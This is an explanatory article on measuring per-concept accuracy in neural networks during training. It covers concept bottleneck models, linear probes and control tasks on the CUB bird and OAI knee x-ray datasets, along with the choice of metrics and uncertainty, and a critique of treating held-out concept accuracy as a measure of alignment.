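# Checking which concepts a neural network has learned: per-concept accuracy during training

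## Concepts, concept labels and the models that are checked

Per-concept accuracy measures how well a neural network predicts one named property of its inputs, such as whether the bird in a photograph has a black wing. Researchers and engineers use it to check whether a network has learned the properties that a person would use for the same job. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs match the answers in a collection of examples. This kind of training rewards right answers regardless of how the network arrives at them.

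In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network that named the right bird species, out of 200, for about 80% of the test photographs. That figure, its task accuracy, doesn't show whether the network has learned properties such as "black wing" and "hooked beak" or something else that happens to go with the species, such as the pond behind a duck. To find out, the builder needs a separate score for each property, and computing that score requires a record of which birds have the property.

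### Terms

A concept is a property of an input that people can name and judge, such as "has a striped wing", "shows a bone spur" or "is a verb". In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) also require that many examples share the property and that it bear directly on the task. "The bird is in flight" meets the looser definition but probably not theirs if the task is to identify species, since birds of almost any species fly. The looser definition is enough for measuring accuracy.

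A concept label is a recorded judgement of whether, or how strongly, a concept is present in one example. It differs from the answer to the task itself (the species, the severity of the disease), which machine-learning papers also call a label. People usually supply concept labels, but Sinha and Zhang describe newer methods that use large language models instead because human annotation is so expensive.

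A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one point in training. A practitioner can score the same concept at successive checkpoints to see how the network's accuracy on it changes. A held-out set consists of examples that the builder keeps out of training and uses only for scoring, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Builders commonly keep two held-out sets, a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score.

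Keeping test examples out of training takes some care. Koh and colleagues divided a collection of knee x-rays by patient, so that no patient's knees appeared in both training and testing. Their bird classifier started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Caltech's page for the bird dataset warns that it overlaps with ImageNet, so the network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

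### Networks trained on the concepts

Practitioners score concepts in two settings. In one, the builder trains the network on the concepts from the start. One such network, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts a value for each concept on a fixed list and then computes its output from those values alone. Koh and colleagues trace the idea to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and identifying animals, which ordinary networks soon overtook in accuracy. They revived it by taking an existing network, resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, and adding a penalty whenever a unit's value differs from the concept label.

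Each training example consists of an input $x$, a vector $c$ of $k$ concept labels, and the correct output $y$. For the knee x-rays, $x$ is the image, $c$ holds the grades for bone spurs and similar findings, and $y$ is the severity of arthritis. The model has two parts. The concept predictor $g$ turns the input into predicted concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the label predictor $f$ turns those into the predicted output, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The whole model is $f(g(x))$, so the input can affect the output only through the $k$ numbers in $\hat{c}$. After training, the model needs no concept labels to make a prediction, but scoring its predicted concepts on held-out examples requires concept labels for those examples too.

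Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. Let $L_{C_j}$ be a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the predicted and recorded values of concept $j$, and let $L_Y$ be the same kind of loss for the output. The superscript $(i)$ marks the $i$-th training example.

In independent training, the builder fits each part on its own, and both learn from the recorded labels:

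$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}); y^{(i)}\big).$$

The label predictor therefore learns from true concept values, but in use it receives predicted values, which contain errors that were absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that this scheme gives the strongest alignment between concepts and their human meaning, but that its weakness is the mismatch between training and use.

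Sequential training removes the mismatch. The builder fits the concept predictor as before, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor on the predicted values $\hat{g}(x^{(i)})$ instead of the true ones. The label predictor can then adapt to the concept predictor's recurring mistakes, but the task labels still have no effect on how the concept predictor is trained.

Joint training fits both parts at once, on a weighted sum of the two losses:

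$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

In joint training, errors on the output also change the concept predictor, so the predicted concepts can shift away from their labels if that helps the task. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much such a shift adds to the total loss, which training minimises. Suppose some change to the weights lowers the output loss by 0.05 and raises the summed concept loss by 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the total loss falls by 0.04, but with $\lambda = 1$ it rises by 0.95. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network trained only on the output loss, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model.

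$\lambda$ has no standard value. Koh and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ with the highest task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high on the validation set, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. On the x-rays, 0.01 was too low, and the concept values drifted away from the labels. The two applications presumably need different weights because they differ in the number of concepts and the type of loss. A reader who knows only that a model was trained jointly therefore can't infer much about how closely its concept values were held to the labels.

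When concepts are yes-or-no, the concept predictor produces an unbounded score for each, called a logit, and a fixed function converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. In their sequential and joint models for birds, Koh and colleagues fed the logits to the label predictor, whereas the independent model's label predictor learned from zeros and ones. A logit can vary more finely than a yes or a no, which is one way leakage can occur. Leakage is information in a concept's value beyond what the concept's own label contains.

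The bottleneck also allows interventions, which replace a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, to see how the output changes. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an imaging artefact for a bone spur can set that entry of $\hat{c}$ to zero and read off the revised severity. For the x-rays, $c_j$ directly replaces $\hat{c}_j$. The bird models that run on logits have no true logit to copy, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of its training values for "absent" and the 95th for "present". They also changed related concepts together, since a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate question for each possible colour.

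An intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling may well improve its prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis. How well an intervention works also depends on the network's structure. If a network predicts concepts and output in parallel from the same input, editing the concepts does not change the output. If the output depends on both the concepts and the raw input, the network may still detect a bone spur from the raw input after a radiologist has deleted it from the concepts.

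### Networks never trained on the concepts

Most networks have no layer of named concepts, so the practitioner works from the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. A linear probe is a linear classifier that the practitioner trains on one layer's activations to predict a property of the input. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because training a probe changes only the probe's own weights and leaves the network's as they were. They mostly trained their probes to predict the same classes that the network was learning, but they pointed out that any other set of labels would work, which is why a probe can test for a concept.

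A probe gives each activation vector $h$ a score $v \cdot h + b$, where $v$ and $b$ are learned, and predicts "present" when the score is positive. The activations are points in a space with one dimension per unit, and the probe places a flat boundary between the points with the concept and those without it. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary, and moving an activation vector in the direction of $v$ raises the probe's score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) called $v$ a concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They used it to measure how much a class score changes when the activations shift slightly in that direction, for example whether a shift towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra".

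Kim and colleagues also defined concepts differently from the builders of bottleneck models. The analyst collects a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images, then trains the probe to separate the two, so there is no need to label every example. In some cases 30 images from a search engine were enough. This takes far less work than annotating a whole dataset, but it is less precise because a random image may also show the concept, such as stripes. Kim and colleagues note that the procedure returns a vector even when the "concept" images are a random assortment, so the existence of a vector is no evidence that the network represents anything. The probe therefore has to separate images it did not train on.

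In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) say that a network has learned a concept at a given layer if the concept's images can be separated from random ones in that layer's activations. Instead of training a classifier to separate them, they subtract the mean activation of all the images, concept and random together, from the mean activation of the concept images, and scale the result to length one. Under strong assumptions about how the activations are distributed, this gives the same direction as the classifier. It also takes less computation, which matters because layers are large (one late layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, has 100,352 activations per image) and because following a concept through training means repeating the calculation at every checkpoint.

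Probes are at least as common in research on language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that judges the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from the network's activations. Belinkov stresses that the probe's accuracy depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each. A bottleneck model's concept accuracy does not depend on a separate probe, because it is measured on the model's own concept units. Because a probe is not part of the original network, its success does not show whether the network uses part of speech when it judges sentiment.

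### The two datasets

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real-world datasets include concept labels, which is partly why they built synthetic ones. Much of the evidence on concept accuracy therefore comes from a few datasets, two of which recur throughout.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took the images from Flickr and the attribute vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds. The dataset has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, and the belly colour group has 15 attributes. For each photograph, one paid worker on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, not a birding expert, judged the attributes. The workers also rated their certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely).

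These judgements are noisy, since one worker may call a belly "red" and another "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow photograph gets it. They then dropped attributes that were present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112. Most later work on bottleneck models uses this version. The vote removes much careless labelling, but it also gives every photograph of a species identical concept labels, whatever the bird's sex or age and whichever parts are in view. A photograph that shows only the head still has the species' label for its tail. Anything in the image that reveals the species also reveals all 112 labels.

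The other dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), an American study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The task is to predict a standard severity grade, which they reduce to four levels. The concepts are 10 graded findings: narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) on each side of the thigh bone and shin bone. They excluded eight rarer findings, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the training x-rays did not show them.

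Radiologists graded the findings image by image, so two knees with the same severity can have different concept labels. OAI is therefore the better test of whether a network detects a concept in each image. However, apart from joint-space narrowing, the study assessed these findings only in participants who had reached a certain severity in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zero, assuming without a radiologist's check that the findings were absent.

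Concept labels can fall short in three ways. First, a label may be missing because nobody judged that concept for that example. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) records these gaps by giving each pair of image and concept one of three values, so that "not annotated" stays distinct from "absent". Second, a label may be wrong. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-wide labels agree with the worker's judgement of the individual photograph for only about 82% of pairs. Where they disagree, at least one of the two must be wrong about that photograph. Third, the task may depend on a concept that nobody put on the list, which therefore has no label in any example. Saralajew and colleagues hold that this is the case for CUB.

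## How per-concept accuracy is computed at each checkpoint

With a labelled held-out set, a practitioner can follow every concept through training in six steps.

1. Fix the held-out set. Use the same labelled examples for every checkpoint, and count how many of them show each concept, since a handful is too few for a precise score.
2. Save checkpoints throughout training, more often at the start if early changes matter. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used 19 checkpoints of two language models: steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then roughly doubling from 1,000 to 143,000.
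3. Score each concept separately at each checkpoint, using only the examples that have a label for it. For a yes-or-no concept, count the true positives (present and predicted present), false negatives (present but missed), false positives (false alarms) and true negatives (absent and predicted absent).
4. Subtract a baseline, which is the score that a method could reach on the same examples without detecting the concept.
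5. Attach an uncertainty to each score.
6. Plot one curve per concept against the training step, with the uncertainty as a band around it. If the gaps between checkpoints double, a logarithmic axis keeps the early ones legible.

### Reading a bottleneck and refitting a probe

With a concept bottleneck model, the practitioner only has to run held-out examples through the checkpoint and read the concept values. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) count a concept as present when its value is 0.5 or more. If the model outputs logits, the equivalent cut-off is usually zero.

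If a network has no concept outputs, the practitioner fits a new probe to the activations at each checkpoint and scores it on the held-out examples. Reusing an old probe doesn't work well because training keeps changing the activations. A direction that separates striped wings from plain ones at step 1,000 may no longer separate them at step 10,000, even if the network still represents stripes in another direction.

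The fitting procedure has to be the same at every checkpoint, with the same kind of probe, training examples and stopping rule, so that any change in the score must come from the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) make this argument for their own probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. In practice, randomness in fitting also causes a little of the change, so it helps to fit each probe several times.

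Wang and colleagues tested 12 concepts in each of the 16 layers of their larger model at 19 checkpoints. Each test used three probes for the real labels and three for a control, so they fitted almost 22,000 probes for this one model. A bottleneck model needs only one pass over the held-out set per checkpoint, however many concepts there are.

### The scores, and when each one misleads

Let TP, FN, FP and TN stand for the four counts (true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives), and let $N$ be their sum. The common scores for a yes-or-no concept are:

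$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP},$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Recall is the share of examples with the concept for which the network predicts "present". Specificity is the share of examples without the concept for which it predicts "absent". F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "present" predictions that are correct.

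Suppose that 80 of 2,000 held-out images show a striped wing. The table compares two checkpoints with a rule that always answers "absent".

| | Found (of 80) | False alarms (of 1,920) | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 0 | 0 | 96.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Checkpoint A | 40 | 20 | 97.0% | 50.0% | 99.0% | 74.5% | 57.1% |
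| Checkpoint B | 64 | 60 | 96.2% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 88.4% | 62.7% |

Accuracy is misleading here because the concept is rare. From checkpoint A to checkpoint B, the network found 24 more striped wings but raised 40 more false alarms. The net 16 extra errors in 2,000 images lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, even though detection improved. A practitioner who plotted only accuracy would see that it was never much better than always answering "absent" and then fell.

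High accuracy on a rare concept may be a real achievement, but it must be compared with the right baseline. Furby and colleagues trained bottleneck models on synthetic pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each of the 52 cards. On randomly drawn cards, the models averaged 99.932% concept accuracy. Since 49 of the 52 cards are absent from any picture, always answering "absent" would score 94.2%, so the models removed nearly all of the remaining error. They also trained a network of the same design without the concept penalty, which averaged 50.25%. That is about what random guessing would score and far below 94.2%, so it is a poor baseline.

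Neither recall nor specificity means much alone, because always answering "present" gives perfect recall and always answering "absent" gives perfect specificity. Balanced accuracy scores both of these rules at 50%, however rare the concept is, so it is a sensible default for comparing concepts. But it gives each example of a rare concept a lot of weight. In the striped-wing example, one missed bird lowers the score as much as 24 false alarms. Checkpoint B's balanced accuracy of 88.4% also doesn't show that 60 of its 124 "present" predictions were wrong, which would matter to anyone who had to check them by hand.

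F1 falls as false alarms increase, but its baseline depends on how common the concept is. Always answering "present" gives an F1 of 7.7% for the striped wing and 66.7% for a concept that appears in half the images. An F1 of 65% is therefore well above the baseline for the striped wing but slightly below it for the more common concept, and a chart that ranks concepts by F1 partly reflects how common they are.

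All these scores depend on the cut-off between "present" and "absent". The improvement from A to B might mean that the network now separates striped wings from plain ones better, or that it gives every image a somewhat higher value, so that more images of both kinds pass the cut-off. The area under the ROC curve can distinguish these two cases. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher value than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Raising every value by the same amount doesn't change the order of the images, so the area stays the same.

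The area under the ROC curve can be high even when the cut-off is badly placed. If a network gives 0.4 to every image with a striped wing and 0.1 to every other image, the area is a perfect 1, yet a cut-off of 0.5 finds no striped wings. A bottleneck model that rounds its concepts to yes or no would then never pass "striped wing" to its label predictor. The area can also be high for a rare concept even when most detections are wrong. A cut-off that finds 72 of the 80 striped wings with a 5% false-alarm rate is at a good point on the ROC curve, but 5% of the 1,920 other images is 96 false alarms, more than the number of correct detections. Papers usually shorten "area under the curve" to AUC, but Schmalwasser and colleagues use AUC for the area under a concept curve over the whole of training, which measures how early and how well a network learns the concept.

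Graded concepts, such as the size of a bone spur, need a different measure. A common choice is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $c_m$ is the recorded value for example $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ the predicted value and $\bar{c}$ the average of the recorded values. Perfect prediction gives 1, always predicting the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number. Because the denominator is the spread of the recorded values, the same size of error gives a lower $R^2$ in a held-out set where nearly every knee is healthy.

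### How uncertain a score is

A proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent examples has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For recall, $n$ is the number of examples that show the concept, not the size of the whole held-out set. Checkpoint B detected 80% of the 80 striped wings, so its recall has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 80}$, or about 4.5 percentage points, and a rough 95% range of 71% to 89%. The standard error of B's accuracy is only 0.4 points because accuracy uses all 2,000 images, but 96% of those images contain no striped wing and so don't make the recall estimate any more precise.

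Comparing checkpoints on the same images removes much of this uncertainty. Suppose a later checkpoint, C, finds 72 of the 80 striped wings, for a recall of 90%. If B and C were scored on different sets of 80, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 5.6 points, and luck could easily explain it, because C's birds might have been easier to see. If both are scored on the same 80 birds, and C finds everything that B found plus eight more, the standard error drops to 3.4 points. Both checkpoints get the same easy and hard birds, so only the birds on which they disagree affect the difference. A fixed set also keeps the frequency of the concept constant. Otherwise, accuracy and F1 could change between checkpoints even if the network had not.

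The formula assumes that examples are independent, but in concept datasets they often aren't. The knee dataset that Koh and colleagues used has almost nine observations per patient, and a network that misjudges one x-ray of a knee is likely to misjudge another taken a year later. Their bird labels apply to whole species, so a concept that belongs to 10 species has, in one sense, only 10 separate cases, however many photographs there are. The practitioner can allow for this by drawing whole patients or species at random with replacement, recomputing the score, repeating this about a thousand times, and using the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

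Resampling the held-out examples shows how much the score depends on which examples were chosen, but it doesn't capture the randomness of training. Furby and colleagues trained each model five times to account for that randomness. Wang and colleagues fitted each probe with three random seeds, which accounts for randomness in the probe but not in the language model. For probes that separate concept images from random ones, the score also depends on the choice of random images. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore recomputed each concept direction against 100 sets of random images after every pass through the training data. In their tests, using more random sets made the score vary less but did not change its average. They recommend at least 60 example images per concept. They also found that curves for single concepts were more erratic than the average over all concepts.

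If a practitioner tests 112 concepts for a change between two checkpoints at the usual 5% level, about five or six will seem to have changed even if none did. So when one curve out of a hundred suddenly dips, it is worth checking whether the dip persists at the next checkpoint before trying to explain it.

### What an average over concepts hides

Averaging over concepts gives a steadier curve but hides which concepts the model has failed to learn. Suppose a model has 112 concepts, the number in the usual bird list, and a mean error of 3.1%. The errors then sum to about 347 percentage points. If six concepts are at chance, with 50% error each, they account for 300 of those points, and the other 106 average less than half a percent each. A model with 3.1% error on every concept would have the same mean.

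Rare concepts make it easier for the mean to hide failures. If a concept appears in 5% of images, always answering "absent" gives an error of only 5%. A model could do this for 69 such concepts, get the other 43 right in every image, and still have a mean error of 3.1%. Averaging balanced accuracy instead would expose the problem, since each of the 69 would score 50%. If a chart has room for only one line besides the mean, a practitioner could plot the worst concept or the lowest tenth.

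All-concepts-correct accuracy is the share of examples for which the model gets every concept on the list right. It suits tasks where one wrong concept makes the whole answer wrong, but it depends heavily on the length of the list and how the errors cluster. With 112 concepts, a 3.1% error rate on each, and independent errors, only about 3% of images would be entirely right. If the errors all fall on the same images, because the model mistakes one species for another with very different markings, up to 96.9% could be entirely right. Careless labels for a single concept can also permanently lower the score, because an image with a wrong label counts as incorrect when the model predicts that concept correctly.

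### Baselines for probes

For a bottleneck model, the score from always choosing the most common answer is usually a sufficient baseline. But a probe learns from labels itself, so it may score high using information that has little to do with the concept. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the words before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. Always choosing the more common answer scored 66.9% on held-out sentences, and a rule based only on the last word before the verb scored 84.7%. The probe reached 93% after about 1,000 training steps, which was 26 points above the first baseline but only 8 above the last-word rule, which uses no network.

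One common baseline is to fit the same probe to an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Random weights still pass on much of the input, which a probe can use, so the gap in accuracy between trained and untrained networks can be small. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe on its second layer was right for 96.6% of words, and the same kind of probe was right for 96.3% on a version whose context-processing layers had random weights. Anyone who plots concept curves from the start of training already has an untrained network to use as this baseline, because the checkpoint at step zero is one.

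Another baseline comes from shuffling the concept labels among the examples and refitting the probe. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to held-out examples, so the probe scores near chance. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high a probe can score by luck on a dataset of that size. This is useful with small sets of concept images, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut that is important in language. Most English words are usually the same part of speech, so a probe can label "walk" correctly by identifying the word and giving it the label it usually had in training, without any information about grammar. Shuffling also breaks the link between word and label, so a probe that relies on this link will still score far above the shuffled baseline.

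Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this shortcut. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech, drawn from the 45 tags in their data in proportion to how often each tag occurs. Then they labelled every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence. A control label is meaningless, but it is consistent, so a probe can learn it by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Since most words in the held-out text also occur in the training text, memorising pays off there too. The selectivity of a probe is its score on the real task minus the score of an identical probe on the control task:

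$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score}_{\text{real}} - \text{score}_{\text{control}}.$$

The table gives their main results for parts of speech, in percent.

| Probe | Activations | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained context layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

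The more flexible probe, which has a hidden layer, scored 0.1 points higher on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise nearly any labelling of words would score well on almost any task. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

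ELMo's second layer and the untrained version differ by 0.3 points in their scores on the real task, but by 10.8 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained version rely on word identity, while probes on the second layer rely more on something ELMo learned.

Wang and colleagues fitted control probes at all 19 checkpoints and found that the control scores hardly changed during training. For many concepts, the selectivity curve was the ordinary curve shifted up or down. Skipping the control may therefore make little difference to a practitioner who only wants to know when a concept improves, but measuring how well the network represents the concept requires it.

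Selectivity has no natural zero, though. For two grammatical concepts (how far a word stands from the word it depends on, and how deep it sits in the sentence's grammatical tree), Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every checkpoint, although the curves rose steadily. Both properties depend on the sentence more than on the word, so they are harder to read from the activations than an arbitrary label for each word. For concepts based on how often words occur, alone or in sequence, selectivity was higher than the real score because the control $R^2$ fell below zero. The words and sequences in the held-out set never appeared in the probe's training set, so memorising didn't help.

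Several researchers object to the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, which makes the control too easy and too unlike language for a fair comparison. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests contradicted this result. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe, and not the network's activations, can account for success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded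 using the activations. This measure penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or complexity to succeed, and it does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

Controls are still useful despite these objections, but a control has to imitate the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will lead to a right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' area under the ROC curve was higher than the second control's by an average of 0.284 in one model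 and 0.263 in another.

In bird photographs, a probe for "black wing" could score well by recognising each species and memorising which ones have black wings. To measure how much this helps, a practitioner could randomly label each species "yes" or "no" and train a probe to predict those labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on "black wing" minus the accuracy on the random labels. High selectivity means that black-winged species are easier to pick out in the activations than an arbitrary group of species. This may be because the network detects black wings, or because those species also share a body shape or a habitat. Subtracting the accuracy on random labels removes the benefit of memorising species, but not the benefit of such a proxy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that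 the activations genuinely encode the property.

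## The case for held-out concept accuracy as the measure of alignment

The usual reason for trusting concept scores comes from Koh and colleagues and concerns interventions. Suppose a radiologist sets a model's "bone spur" value to zero and the predicted severity drops. She can learn from the drop how the model uses bone spurs only if that value represented bone spurs. If it had come to track something else, she changed that instead, and the new severity means little.

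Koh and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the match between the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$ and the true concepts $c$. They argue that interventions are valid to the extent that the two match. A model with perfect concept accuracy on every possible input would be aligned by definition. Nobody can test every input, but accuracy on a held-out set estimates alignment. If that accuracy is low, the predicted values may not correspond to the concepts at all, so there is no reason to expect meaningful results from changing them.

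The weak step in the argument is going from a held-out set to every possible input. If the examples are a random sample from some population and the labels are right, a concept's held-out accuracy estimates how often the model gets that concept right in that population, but not on other kinds of input. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to a model that has learned a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the data but not in general. If all the birds with striped wings in a collection, and no others, are on water, a model that detects water will score perfectly on stripes. Splitting the collection into training and held-out parts doesn't help, because both parts have the same skew.

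### How accurate the concepts were

The table gives the average errors that Koh and colleagues measured on their test sets. RMSE (root mean squared error) is the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and label. The last row is for a standard network trained without concept labels, whose concept errors they measured with linear probes.

| Model | Concept RMSE, x-rays | Task RMSE, x-rays | Concept error, birds | Task error, birds |
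|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.529 | 0.435 | 3.4% | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.527 | 0.418 | 3.4% | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.543 | 0.418 | 3.1% | 19.9% |
| Standard, with probes | 0.680 | 0.441 | 9.3% | 17.5% |

The x-ray concepts were each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, so always guessing the average would give an RMSE of about 1. The bottleneck models' RMSE of 0.53 therefore means that they account for roughly 72% of the variation in the grades, compared with 54% for the probes. Most of the bird attributes are rare, so F1 shows the difference better than the error rate does. It averaged 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes.

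These results show that training on concepts makes them much easier to read from the network. The results are less conclusive about what the standard network had learned. On the x-rays, the probe score comes from the best of several layers, but on the birds Koh and colleagues probed only one layer, and a different layer might have given a better score. They also tried a self-explaining neural network, which is designed to encourage interpretable internal features without concept labels. Probes on it did no better on the x-rays (0.676). Even an accurate probe would not have been enough for their purposes, because it is unclear how to change a network's activations so that only one concept changes.

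Besides average accuracy, Koh and colleagues plotted a histogram of the accuracy of individual concepts, averaged over several training runs, and concluded that the bottleneck models predict each one well. A histogram shows whether some concepts have much lower accuracy than the rest, but not which ones. But the x-ray histogram covers only 10 findings, because they had already dropped the rarer ones, which had too few positive examples to predict accurately and made the severity predictions worse when included. Their conclusion that the models predict every concept well is partly a result of that selection.

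### What concept accuracy costs

High concept accuracy would be an impractical goal if it ruined the output. To measure this trade-off, Koh and colleagues trained joint models with different values of $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss, and plotted task error against concept error. There was little trade-off on the x-rays. There was some on the birds, where joint models with a low $\lambda$ and the standard network classified species more accurately. They conclude that overall there is no trade-off, which seems too favorable, since the independent and sequential models misclassify about 24% of birds and the standard network 17.5%.

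Concept labels can also save training data. On the x-rays, a sequential model with about a quarter of the data matched a standard network with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified setting in which inputs are normally distributed and everything is linear. As the number of examples grows,

$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, standard model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

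Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $r$ is the noise variance of the concept labels divided by that of the output labels. Excess error is the error beyond what the best possible model would make. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and $r = 0.1$, the bound is 0.1, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error. The advantage shrinks as the concept labels get noisier.

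### Whether accurate concepts made interventions work

If held-out accuracy measures alignment, and alignment makes interventions valid, then replacing an accurate model's predicted concepts with the true ones should improve its output. Koh and colleagues tested this by simulating an expert who supplies the recorded label for any concept. On the x-rays, they ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved severity predictions on the validation set, then corrected them in that order. Correcting the first two concepts lowered the task RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

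For the bird photographs, they corrected groups of related attributes in random order. If a part of the bird was not visible, they set its attributes to "absent" instead of using the species' label. The independent model's accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They consider the results optimistic because they assumed an expert who never misidentifies an attribute.

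In the joint x-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, the concept values had drifted away from the labels, and replacing those values with the true ones made the severity predictions slightly worse. This failure fits well with the argument for using held-out concept accuracy to measure alignment.

Other results fit less well. Among the bird models in the table, the joint model had the lowest concept error, but interventions did not improve its accuracy. They helped the independent model most, although its concept error was slightly higher. Koh and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was the somewhat arbitrary logit values they substituted for "present" and "absent". When they trained another joint model whose label predictor received probabilities instead of logits, interventions did improve accuracy, but its task error without interventions was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the original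 joint model.

The clearest counterexample comes from the x-ray task, where Koh and colleagues replaced the label predictor, a small three-layer network, with a single linear layer. This doesn't affect the concept predictor in the independent and sequential models, so their concept accuracy stayed exactly the same. Task accuracy was similar, but interventions helped less. Koh and colleagues could not explain why, and concluded that task and concept accuracy together are not enough to determine how well interventions will work.

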